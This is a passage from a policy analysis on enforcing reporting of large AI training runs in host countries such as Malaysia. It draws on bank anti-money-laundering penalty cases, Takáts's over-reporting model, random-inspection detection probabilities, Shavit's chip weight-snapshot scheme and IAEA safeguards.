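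Fixed-threshold reports and suspicious activity reports make up for each other's weaknesses. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, points out that the duty to report deposits over $10,000 is easy to enforce, because officials can check the amount afterwards. But money launderers also know the limit and split large deposits to stay below it. The United States therefore added the suspicious activity report in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague, so that launderers could not plan around a fixed rule.

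Cash reports may reveal little by themselves. TD Bank filed nearly 2,000 of them, covering more than $85 million, on a Pennsylvania company that claimed to be a travel agency. According to FinCEN, the bank never reported this cash activity as suspicious, although the pattern made little sense for a travel agency.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them instantly. Australian banks have 10 business days to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. The bank later gave some deposits a new transaction code without updating the software that selected transactions for reporting. The bank then missed the deadline for 53,506 reports between November 2012 and September 2015, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia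 Limited* (2018). The late reports covered about 95% of the reportable transactions at the machines and totaled A$624.7 million. The bank discovered the error only when AUSTRAC, the agency that receives the reports, pointed out anomalies in them.

The court approved a penalty of A$125 million for the late cash reports. It approved the same amount for 149 late or missing reports of suspicious activity, or about 360 times as much per report. The bank had repeatedly failed to report obvious laundering patterns it had already identified, whereas the late cash reports all came from one software error. The other A$450 million of the A$700 million total was for failures to monitor customers and assess risks.

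The bank corrected the software and improved its monitoring. The court also faulted the bank for giving too little thought to dropping suspicious customers, and for allowing some of them 30 days' notice, during which they could keep moving money.

### Westpac, 2020

Australian banks must also report international transfers, whatever the amount. Westpac sent 19,502,841 of these reports late, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020). The transfers in those reports totaled more than A$11 billion and made up over 72% of all Westpac's incoming transfers between November 2013 and September 2018.

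AUSTRAC had asked about Westpac's transfer reports in 2013 and recommended a review, but the bank's review did not find the gap. Some employees noticed it in May 2017 and others that August, but nobody told senior management. The officer responsible for money laundering reports learned of it in May 2018, and the bank informed AUSTRAC on August 15, eight weeks after the Commonwealth Bank judgment. That judgment may have encouraged Westpac to come forward, though the officer had begun escalating the matter before the judgment.

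The court ordered Westpac to pay A$1.3 billion, which the Library of Congress (2020) converted to about US$919 million, for all its breaches. These included poor checks on 262 customers whose transactions showed signs of payments for child abuse material. Each late report carried a maximum penalty of at least A$17 million, so the theoretical maximum for the late reports alone was more than A$330 trillion. The judge treated multiplying penalties in this way as largely meaningless.

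Westpac ended the arrangements with four foreign banks that had produced many of the unreported transfers, and closed a product for small international payments. Piper Alderman's *AUSTRAC is back* notes that the bank's chief executive resigned and its chairman retired.

### TD Bank, 2024

TD Bank's reporting failures came mainly from underspending on compliance. FinCEN found that managers had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and that staff fell months behind in reviewing alerts. The bank filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports and more than 4,000 cash reports late, and over 1,000 other cash reports were inaccurate. Some of these omitted the man who brought the cash to the counter, which led investigators to the wrong people.

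Government investigators uncovered TD Bank's failures, and the bank reported its suspicions about several groups of customers only after receiving subpoenas or other inquiries. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement published by the IRS, states that the bank did not voluntarily disclose its wrongdoing and that 92% of its transaction volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

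FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty on TD Bank, which could meet part of it with payments to other agencies. The Justice Department based its own penalty on the number of days instead of the number of reports. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* explains that the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering program. The 3,591 days from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023 give a maximum of about $1.8 billion. After a 20% reduction for partial cooperation, that is close to the criminal fine of $1.43 billion.

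TD Bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while under investigation. It had to accept an outside monitor for four years, review old transactions for missing reports, and, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures*, limit its growth. FinCEN had already penalized the bank in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions, but that did not prevent a decade of similar failures, during which the bank spent far less on compliance than its competitors.

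### Penalty per report

| Failure | Number of reports | Penalty | Penalty per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, late cash reports | 53,506 | A$125 million | A$2,300 |
| Commonwealth Bank, late or missing reports of suspicions | 149 | A$125 million | A$839,000 |
| Westpac, late transfer reports | 19,502,841 | A$1.3 billion, including other breaches | At most A$67 |
| TD Bank, late or inaccurate reports | More than 11,000 | US$1.3 billion from FinCEN, including other breaches | At most US$118,000 |

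These cases are good precedents for a large total penalty but poor ones for a large penalty per report. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty for one undeclared training run would have to be $250 million if the chance of detection were 20%, which is roughly 400 times the highest rate in the table. All three banks agreed to their penalties, so no judge had to decide whether such sums would survive a legal challenge. The banks also had valuable businesses in the country that punished them, unlike a shell company renting a data hall.

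The daily fine on TD Bank is a better model for a host country because it doesn't depend on how many forms a company didn't send. At $500,000 a day, a developer that failed to report for the 89 days in the earlier example would owe $44.5 million, which is far below $250 million but more than the run's computing cost.

The cases also show that officials can detect missing reports without visiting a bank. AUSTRAC found Commonwealth Bank's error because the reports it did receive looked wrong. Visits can also miss violations. AUSTRAC assessed Westpac's checks on its partner banks in 2016 and found no violation, but Westpac later admitted to 96 violations of the rules for those checks.

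### The crying wolf model

Takáts argues that high fines can also make reports less useful. He disagrees with Becker's case for maximum penalties here because a bank is an informant about someone else's crime, and an informant under too much pressure will report everyone. In his model, a bank and a government deal with a single money transfer in five steps:

1. The transfer is money laundering with probability α, and otherwise legal.
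2. The bank decides whether to pay a cost m to monitor it. Monitoring gives the bank a signal, high or low, that is correct with probability δ.
3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, which costs c.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and chooses the probability I with which its investigation will uncover the truth.
5. If the government proves money laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine F. Reporting an innocent customer carries no fine.

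After a low signal, the chance that the transfer is nevertheless money laundering is:

β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ (α + δ − 2αδ)

If I₀ is the probability of investigation for an unreported transfer, the bank reports even a transfer that looks innocent when:

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 80% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 80 of the criminal transfers and 180 of the legal ones. If it reports only those 260, about 31% of its reports are correct, while fewer than 3% of the unreported transfers are criminal. Suppose also that the government's best choice is to investigate each transfer with a probability equal to twice the chance that it is criminal. It then investigates about 62% of reported transfers and 5% of unreported ones, and uncovers about 50 of the 100 criminal transfers.

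If a report costs the bank $100 and monitoring costs $50 per transfer, the fine has to be at least about $17,600 for the bank to monitor and report as intended. Above about $68,000, reporting all 1,000 transfers costs the bank less than risking a fine on any of them. The reports then contain no information, so the government can do no better than investigate each transfer with a probability of 20%. It uncovers 20 criminal transfers instead of 50, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

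Takáts recommends lower fines and, where those are not enough, a fee for each report to discourage banks from reporting customers who look innocent. He also finds, surprisingly, that the fine should be lower when money laundering does more harm. The government investigates more in those cases, so a bank is more likely to be caught for any report it failed to file and is already under more pressure to report.

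### Evidence on over-reporting

Takáts bases his case on the United States in the decade before 2006. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable, and regulators complained of "defensive filing". This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and estimates of laundered money are very rough.

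Reporting has grown a great deal since then. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that police or prosecutors followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. Banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful, and they may not hear when an investigator uses a report. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true if investigators search a large database in which most entries are never useful.

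The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared the reports that banks filed before and after inspections with those of other banks. Inspections increased the number of reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. However, the study examined inspections, not very large fines. In Takáts's model, more pressure improves reporting until the fine becomes excessive, so the pressure on Italian banks may not have reached that point. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still describe excessive and useless reports as a crucial problem for anti-money-laundering rules.

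Another reply is that the bank in the model can send only a yes or a no. Real reports describe the transactions, and an authority with good software can rank the reports, so a large number of weak reports does less damage than in the model.

The bank cases nonetheless show the pressure to over-report that Takáts describes. Of Commonwealth Bank's 149 failures to report suspicions, 138 involved customers it had recently reported for similar activity or whom the police had already contacted it about. Those 138 accounted for A$110 million of the A$125 million. The court had good reason to want the reports, since they could have contained new transactions, but the safest response for another bank is to report the same customer repeatedly. TD Bank must now file a report on an old transaction if FinCEN, the monitor or an outside consultant recommends it, and it faces no penalty for filing too many.

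### Counting chips and judging tenants

Over-reporting should be much less of a problem with large training runs, because there are few of them and a law can define them by a compute threshold. If a host country had 50 large halls with four reporting tenants each, monthly reports would come to 2,400 a year, which a small office could process. A developer that cautiously reported a run of 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, would do no harm, since officials could see the figure and set the report aside.

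This changes if operators must also report "suspicious" use, because they know little about what their tenants' computers do. Suppose 10 of the country's 200 tenants are hiding a large run. A steady electricity load makes operators suspect 8 of them, along with 76 of the 190 innocent tenants. If operators reported only these 84 tenants, inspectors with time for 20 visits would find about two hidden runs.

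If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a tenant's hidden run, an operator that didn't report the tenant has a 20% chance of being penalized for it. The penalty here is $19 million, the amount that outweighed the rent in the earlier example. Even a tenant that looks innocent has a 1.7% chance of hiding a run, so not reporting it costs the operator about $65,000 on average. If a report costs $1,000, the operator will report every tenant, and the same 20 inspections will then find only one hidden run.

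In this example, the fine would have to be between about $53,000 and $290,000 to make operators report only the tenants they really suspect. A reporting fee would have to be at least $64,000 per report to have the same effect, and no operator would willingly pay that to help the government. A host country should therefore reserve the high penalty for facts that an operator can check, and for deliberate concealment of a run the operator knows about. For suspicions, a low penalty or a voluntary hotline would produce more useful information.

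A drawback of dropping the duty to report suspicions is that developers can plan around a fixed threshold, as money launderers do. The American cash rule partly deals with this by adding up smaller transactions. A host country can do the same with chips rented under several contracts or by affiliated companies. It can also require a report on specific events, such as a tenant refusing to sign a declaration of use. These rules will miss some evasion that an alert employee would notice, but they don't require the operator to guess what a tenant is computing.

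### Refusing risky customers

A bank can also protect itself by refusing a customer, which is called de-risking. After July 2017 Westpac ended many relationships with foreign banks that did not meet its risk or business objectives. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) found that de-risking particularly affected small money-transfer companies, charities working abroad and foreign banks with few transactions. It listed profitability as the main reason, since these customers often earn a bank too little to justify the cost of checking them.

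Colocation operators would probably behave similarly. At the rent assumed earlier, a tenant using 10 megawatts pays $18 million a year and one using 1 megawatt pays $1.8 million. If the operator keeps 20% of this as profit and has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $19 million for a tenant's undeclared run, it would refuse the smaller tenant if it thought the chance of such a run in a year was above about 9%. It would keep the larger tenant unless it was almost certain that such a run would happen.

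So the operator would turn away universities and startups, which are the least able to carry out a large run, and keep the tenants the host should worry about most. Setting the fine in proportion to the tenant's power, at $1.9 million per megawatt in this example, would remove that bias. An operator could also refuse all Chinese developers because it cannot tell which are hiding something. Sparing operators that obtained a signed declaration, as suggested earlier for unpaid fines, would also discourage this.

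Large operators in Johor are unlikely to refuse their main customers in any case. DayOne would lose most of its revenue without its largest customer. If DayOne or Bridge turned away smaller tenants, they could move to a less careful operator or another country, where the host would learn nothing about them.

Evicting a tenant may also come too late. TD Bank let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close, according to the IRS. A tenant with 50,000 B200 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days, before a 30-day notice period ended. An operator that suspects an undeclared run should tell the authorities before it tells the tenant, and the lease should let the operator cut the tenant's power as soon as officials order it to.

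## What random inspection means and how much it detects

In the earlier example, a $250 million penalty deters a company only if the host country catches about 20% of unreported training runs. A small team making random visits can reach that rate, but only if evidence of a run survives long after it ends. If inspectors have to visit during a run to detect it, they will miss almost every run.

### Types of inspection

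"Random" describes how officials choose a site and "unannounced" describes how much warning they give, so a visit can be one without the other. The OPCW selects chemical plants for inspection partly at random but gives them up to five days' notice. Police acting on a tip arrive without notice at an address they chose deliberately.

| Type | How officials choose the site | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By lot, from a list on which every site has a chance | With or without |
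| Unannounced | By any method | None |
| Routine | By a calendar, such as once a year for each site | Usually given |
| Risk-based | By a score, such as one for size or past violations | With or without |
| For-cause | Because something points to a violation there | Usually none |
| Continuous | No choice: inspectors or instruments stay at every covered site | Does not apply |

Abungu and colleagues asked for random inspections but did not say whether operators should get notice. Whether they should depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A tenant with a day's warning can stop a training run and clear its machines, so inspectors who want to see the training itself have to arrive unannounced. Notice does much less harm if the inspectors are checking records that the tenant can no longer change.

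A lottery gives every tenant some chance of inspection, even one with connections in the ministry, and makes it harder for officials to spare a favored company or harass an unpopular one. It also lets the government estimate how common violations are, which targeted visits can't do because officials pick those sites for looking suspicious. The estimate is rough when there are few visits. If inspectors visited ten of 55 sites at random and found no violations, as many as 13 of the 55 could still be breaking the rules (at the usual 95% confidence level).

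The drawback is that many random visits go to sites where a violation was unlikely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective for confirming where chips are. But because visits take a lot of labor, it would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where less laborious checks have turned up an anomaly. The paper covers American export control, where inspectors must travel around the world. A host country's inspectors can drive to most of its data centers, so it can more easily accept some wasted visits.

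### Ten visits to 55 data centers

Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centers were operating, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. Suppose a developer carries out one undeclared 60-day run at one of the 55. Suppose also that officials make one-day visits on random dates, each to a site chosen with equal probability, and that an inspector who arrives during the run always recognizes it.

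Each visit goes to the right site with a probability of 1/55 and falls during the run with a probability of 60/365. The chance that at least one of n visits coincides with the run is:

1 − (1 − 1/55 × 60/365)ⁿ

Ten visits a year give about a 3% chance of detection. Raising that to 50% would take about 232 visits a year, or more than four to every operating data center in the country.

Detection becomes much more likely if evidence of the run remains readable for a year after it starts, because inspectors then only have to visit the right site at some point that year. Visiting ten different sites gives them a 10/55 chance, or about 18%, and visiting an eleventh raises it to the 20% used in the penalty example.

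| Random visits a year | Inspectors must arrive during the run | Evidence lasts one year | Evidence lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 6% | 36% | 74% |
| 40 | 11% | 73% | 98% |

The last two columns assume that officials never visit the same site twice in one year. Keeping the evidence for a year improves detection as much as increasing visits from ten to about 67, and it costs far less. If a tenant recorded the activity of 5,000 chips once a minute for a year, at eight bytes per reading, the log would be about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Before hiring more inspectors, a host country should therefore require companies to keep records. The tenant must also send copies to someone outside its control throughout the run.

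Keeping records longer is less useful if the host country wants to stop a training run rather than punish the company for not reporting it. Inspectors who find a 60-day run in old records will usually find it after the model is finished, when it is too late to intervene. The penalty still deters companies, because they know the risk when they decide whether to report.

The 18% is also an upper limit, since inspectors will not recognize every run from its records. If they recognize half, ten visits detect 9% of runs, and the host needs 22 visits to reach 20%.

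The chance of detection also depends on the number of sites. CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* cites a market research firm's count of 46 operating facilities in 2025, which would raise the chance for ten visits to 22%. Once all 117 approved data centers are running, ten visits will give only about an 8.5% chance, and the inspectorate would need about 21 visits a year to keep its current detection rate.

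### Designing the lottery

If officials never repeat a site within a year, a tenant whose data center they inspect in January knows it is safe until December. Putting every site back into the draw after each visit removes that safe period, which is worth the small drop in the chance of detection, from 18% to about 17% with ten visits.

Officials can also give larger data centers more tickets in the lottery. Three sites in Johor seem to hold most of the overseas computing power with likely Chinese tenants, so a lottery with equal chances would waste many visits on other sites. Suppose these three sites get ten tickets each and the other 52 get one each. With ten draws a year, the yearly chance of at least one visit rises from 17% to 73% for each of the three and falls to about 12% for each of the others.

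A weighted lottery of this kind is both risk-based and random. If officials sent all ten visits to the three large sites, developers could move to any of the other 52 without risking inspection. Officials should base the weights on something measurable, such as contracted power, and fix them before the draw. Otherwise they could use the weights to target a company while claiming it was chosen at random.

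### Sampling chips within a data center

Inspectors at a data center with 5,000 chips can't examine them all, so they need a second lottery. Let q be the share of chips with an irregularity, such as a serial number that doesn't match the tenant's declaration. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one irregular chip, they must check at least this many:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one irregular chip, inspectors need to check 59 chips if 5% are irregular and 299 if 1% are. In a hall with only 5,000 chips, inspectors who don't check any chip twice need slightly fewer, about 290 in the 1% case. If only 10 of the 5,000 chips are irregular, they need about 1,300 checks. Finding nothing in 59 checks makes it unlikely that more than 5% of the chips are irregular, but it doesn't prove that none are.

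The size of the total stock hardly matters unless it is small, so 59 checks work about as well for 50,000 chips as for 5,000. The inspectors have to select the chips at random themselves, from a complete list and at the last moment. If the tenant chooses which racks to open, the formula doesn't apply.

Random checks are much more likely to include a chip used in a large training run than to detect smuggling, because smugglers may remove a few dozen chips from a hall, while a flagship run occupies thousands. If a run uses half the chips in a hall, five random checks have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But a chip looks the same after training a model, so this helps only if inspectors can tell from an individual chip what it has been doing.

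Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a lottery that needs no site visits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would draw serial numbers from a register of exported chips. The owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and send it back. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Disruption should be small, since a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center found that the center already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. A host country could run the same lottery using its own offices. If 5% of its registered chips had left the country, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This method can detect smuggling but not undeclared training, because delivering a chip proves only that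 it was nearby.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the paper that Abungu and colleagues cite in their footnote on penalties, proposes a way to learn from individual chips what they have been training. Chinchilla is a language model that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2022. A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers divide its weights among many chips. During training, each chip always holds an up-to-date part of the model. Shavit's scheme uses this in five steps:

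1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies its part of the weights to the owner's storage. The timing must be unpredictable, or the owner could swap in false weights just before the copy.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
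3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the whole model.
4. Inspectors draw chips by lot from a register of all chips, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one.
5. On a separate group of computers that both sides trust, they retrain short parts of the run and check whether the results match the transcript.

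The inspectors never see the data or the weights, because both stay inside the trusted computers. A developer that refuses to account for a snapshot gives the inspectors reason to suspect it, as a company does when it refuses to show an auditor its books.

Shavit also calculates how many chips the inspectors must draw. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between rounds of inspection, the number per round is at least:

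ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, T is the run's length in days, C is the total number of chips, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

One of Shavit's examples has 100,000 H100 chips and a training run of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. About 3,800 chips at full speed could complete the run in 30 days, so a chip drawn at random has a 3.8% chance of being one of them. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would have recorded at least one by the end of the run. Each draw has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and roughly 63 draws a month give a 90% chance of exposing it. Shavit calculates a total of 771 draws for the year, fewer than 1% of the chips.

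Detecting smaller runs takes many more checks. To catch one the size of GPT-3, about 3×10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year. The number of checks also grows in proportion to the total number of chips. The 90% chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken early in a long run can't show that the run later passed the threshold. A host that wants the same chance of catching any run above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need to use 5×10²⁴ in the formula.

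Shavit estimates that inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP with 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 230 people, slightly fewer than the number of inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. This scheme is the most promising answer to the weakness of ordinary random visits because it finds large runs with so few checks.

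### What the snapshots require

The scheme needs several things that a host country can't provide alone. Chipmakers would have to build the snapshot function into signed firmware and stop owners from installing older versions without it. Governments would need a reliable register of who owns each chip, and inspectors would need to recognize tampered chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips already on the market in 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

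Proving that a transcript is genuine is harder. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random starting weights of a model it never trained, or report one long run as several short ones. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a known formula, so that inspectors can check them, and making developers commit to their data and settings before training begins. This approach doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its data during training. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit leaves a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

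Training is also hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until that changes, some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then rule out a prohibited run only on the chips the owner let them monitor, and a developer planning a secret run would use the exempt ones.

Progress since 2023 has mostly been in locating chips. Avellar and Grunewald list ten verification methods that they consider feasible within about a year, and weight snapshots are not among them. One of the ten estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal from a known server. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly to appear first on Blackwell chips. This method does not show what a chip is calculating. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying international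 AI agreements and conclude that the methods for monitoring known chips are still unfinished. A host country that started random inspections in 2027 would therefore have to rely on usage logs, electricity records and reports from tenants and operators.

### Short-notice random inspections at nuclear plants

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities to verify that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Plants that make reactor fuel pose a problem similar to that of data centers, because uranium arrives and leaves throughout the year and an annual stocktaking can miss material that came and went between counts. The agency therefore uses short-notice random inspections, which rely on declarations the operator must make before it knows that inspectors are coming.

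The country sends the IAEA the plant's design as soon as it decides to build, and inspectors compare the drawings with the building. The country also reports its stocks of nuclear material and any changes to them. For short-notice inspections, the operator adds frequent declarations to an electronic "mailbox", stating what is in each uranium cylinder or finished fuel assembly. The operator can't alter an entry, and each item has to stay at the plant for an agreed period.

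The standard safeguards agreement of 1972 requires a week's notice for most routine inspections and 24 hours for certain plants with more sensitive material. It also lets the agency make some routine visits without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling", though it doesn't specify how to choose them. Short-notice inspections typically give a day's warning or less. Many countries have only one or two fuel plants, so random selection mostly determines when inspectors visit rather than which plant they visit.

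At the plant, the inspectors hold a second lottery. According to the IAEA's guide for designers of fuel plants, they select items at random, then count, weigh or measure them. They look for three sizes of falsification, and each has a rough equivalent in a data hall:

| Falsification | At a fuel plant | In a data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Gross defect | An empty container in place of a full one | A server case with no chips inside |
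| Partial defect | Some fuel rods missing from an assembly | Some chips missing from a server |
| Bias defect | Very small amounts removed again and again | Chip-hours slightly understated every month |

Inspectors can find an empty container by counting items, but they need precise measurements to detect a small, repeated loss. If they are looking for a hidden flagship training run, they can mostly ignore the smallest falsifications, since no developer could hide thousands of chips in a 1% error.

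A host country could set up a similar mailbox at little cost. Under the illustrative reporting duty, a tenant reports its chip-hours every month, so it has weeks to decide what to declare. If its machines automatically sent a sealed total every day, the tenant would have to commit to a figure before it knew whether an inspector was coming. Giving it a few hours' notice of an inspection would then do little harm, because inspectors could check the machines against a declaration the tenant could no longer change.

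In 2018, about 275 IAEA inspectors made more than 3,000 field visits, or about 11 visits per inspector. At that rate, the ten yearly visits in the Malaysian example would need about one inspector. The comparison is rough, since IAEA inspectors travel farther and often work in teams, but it suggests that the cost of visits is not the main obstacle.

### Data centers missing from the list

A lottery can't select a data center that nobody has listed. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where its inspectors focused on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities, as Avellar and Grunewald recount.

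If one in five unreported runs took place at unlisted sites, ten visits would detect 14.5% of all unreported runs instead of 18%. The real effect could be worse, because developers that want to hide would look for unlisted sites, where the chance of detection is zero however high the penalty is.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data center can be before outsiders stop noticing it. At about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, large cooling equipment on a small building stands out in satellite images. In one test with a small sample, an image classifier found every data center above that size but none below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter shipping container. If the owner actively hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection.

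B200 chips drawing 1.4 megawatts can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days, and they would fit in a site that satellites miss. The host country has better sources than an outside observer because it can ask its power company for records of large new connections and its customs office for records of chip imports. Electricity records alone leave many candidate sites, because factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also draw steady power. Import records narrow the search considerably if they cover the right chips.

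Malaysia plans to make data centers declare only the chips that are subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A hall full of Chinese-made AI chips could therefore be missing from any inspection list based on those declarations. If inspectors are looking for undeclared training runs, the list should be based on each site's electrical capacity, regardless of which chips it contains.

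The host also needs another way to reach unlisted buildings. It could reserve a few visits a year to follow up on tips from employees, unexplained electricity use and chip shipments to unlisted addresses. These are for-cause inspections, so the written record should state the evidence for each one, just as it records the draw for a random visit.

### Continuous monitoring

Some proposed international treaties would replace occasional visits with permanent supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would be allowed only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. The agreement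 is meant to prevent the creation of AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely. An 18% chance of detecting a violation is too low if a single violation could be disastrous.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses cameras inside data centers. Data centers already have security cameras, but international inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or modifies any. A camera can't show what a chip is calculating, so inspectors would need other measurements for that. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and six include challenge inspections at suspicious sites.

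Continuous monitoring removes the problem of timing, but it needs far more staff. Keeping one inspector on duty at a site around the clock takes about five people, so 55 sites would need about 275 inspectors, as many as the IAEA had for the whole world. Shavit also warns that the strictest verification measures may make countries less willing to comply, citing the history of arms control. Continuous monitoring is no better than random inspection at finding undeclared sites, although very low limits on unmonitored chips would make such sites illegal in themselves.

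A host country that only wants companies to report their runs does not need permanent inspectors at every site. It could continuously monitor the electricity supply to every large hall, which takes no inspectors on site, and use random visits to find out what the power was used for. A permanent presence at the three large sites in Johor would take only about 15 people, so Malaysia could station inspectors there and use the lottery for the other sites.

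## Field evidence on random inspections

A $250 million penalty deters a company only if the company takes the 20% risk of detection seriously and inspectors report what they find. Economists have tested both conditions in workplaces, factories and town halls where governments assigned inspections or auditors at random. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in data centers.

### What a visit changes at the site

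Safety officials often inspect a workplace after an accident. Injuries there would probably fall anyway, because a more ordinary year usually follows an unusually bad one, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the drop to the inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even statistical matching can give highly inaccurate results. Choosing sites by lottery avoids this problem because the selected and unselected sites differ only by chance.

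California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 16%) and injury costs by 26% (8% to 40%). Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

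A later nationwide study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), used a program in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. This implies that similar workplaces without an inspection averaged about 27 serious injuries in that time, so these were dangerous sites with many hazards to correct.

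Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has used public lotteries to select municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money, and the lotteries have selected some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used 17 lotteries between 2006 and 2013 to compare these municipalities with others having their first audit. Previously audited municipalities had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts, a statistically significant difference. The audits had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies. The estimate was a 2% reduction, but the data were consistent with anything from a 10% reduction to a 6% increase.

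These effects are modest, but they may not capture the lottery's full effect. The municipalities that were not selected knew they could be, as did many of the workplaces. If that risk made them more careful, comparing them with the inspected sites misses the improvement. A reporting penalty depends mainly on this deterrent effect, because it is meant to influence companies that inspectors may never visit.

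### What the risk of a visit changes

A 2009 experiment in Brazil comes closest to measuring the effect of audit risk. Zamboni and Litschig analyzed the experiment, and Avis and colleagues summarize the results. The comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Under the penalties Brazilian officials faced, this reduced the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption by only about 20%.

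Even when an audit is guaranteed, it may not be enough to deter misreporting. In an Indonesian experiment by Benjamin Olken, about 24% of the money that villages reported spending on infrastructure projects was missing. When villages knew they would be audited, the missing share fell by 8 percentage points, or about a third. Olken attributed the limited effect to the fact that the audits mostly uncovered mismanagement rather than theft. Audits hardly raise the chance of punishment if they can't prove an offense.

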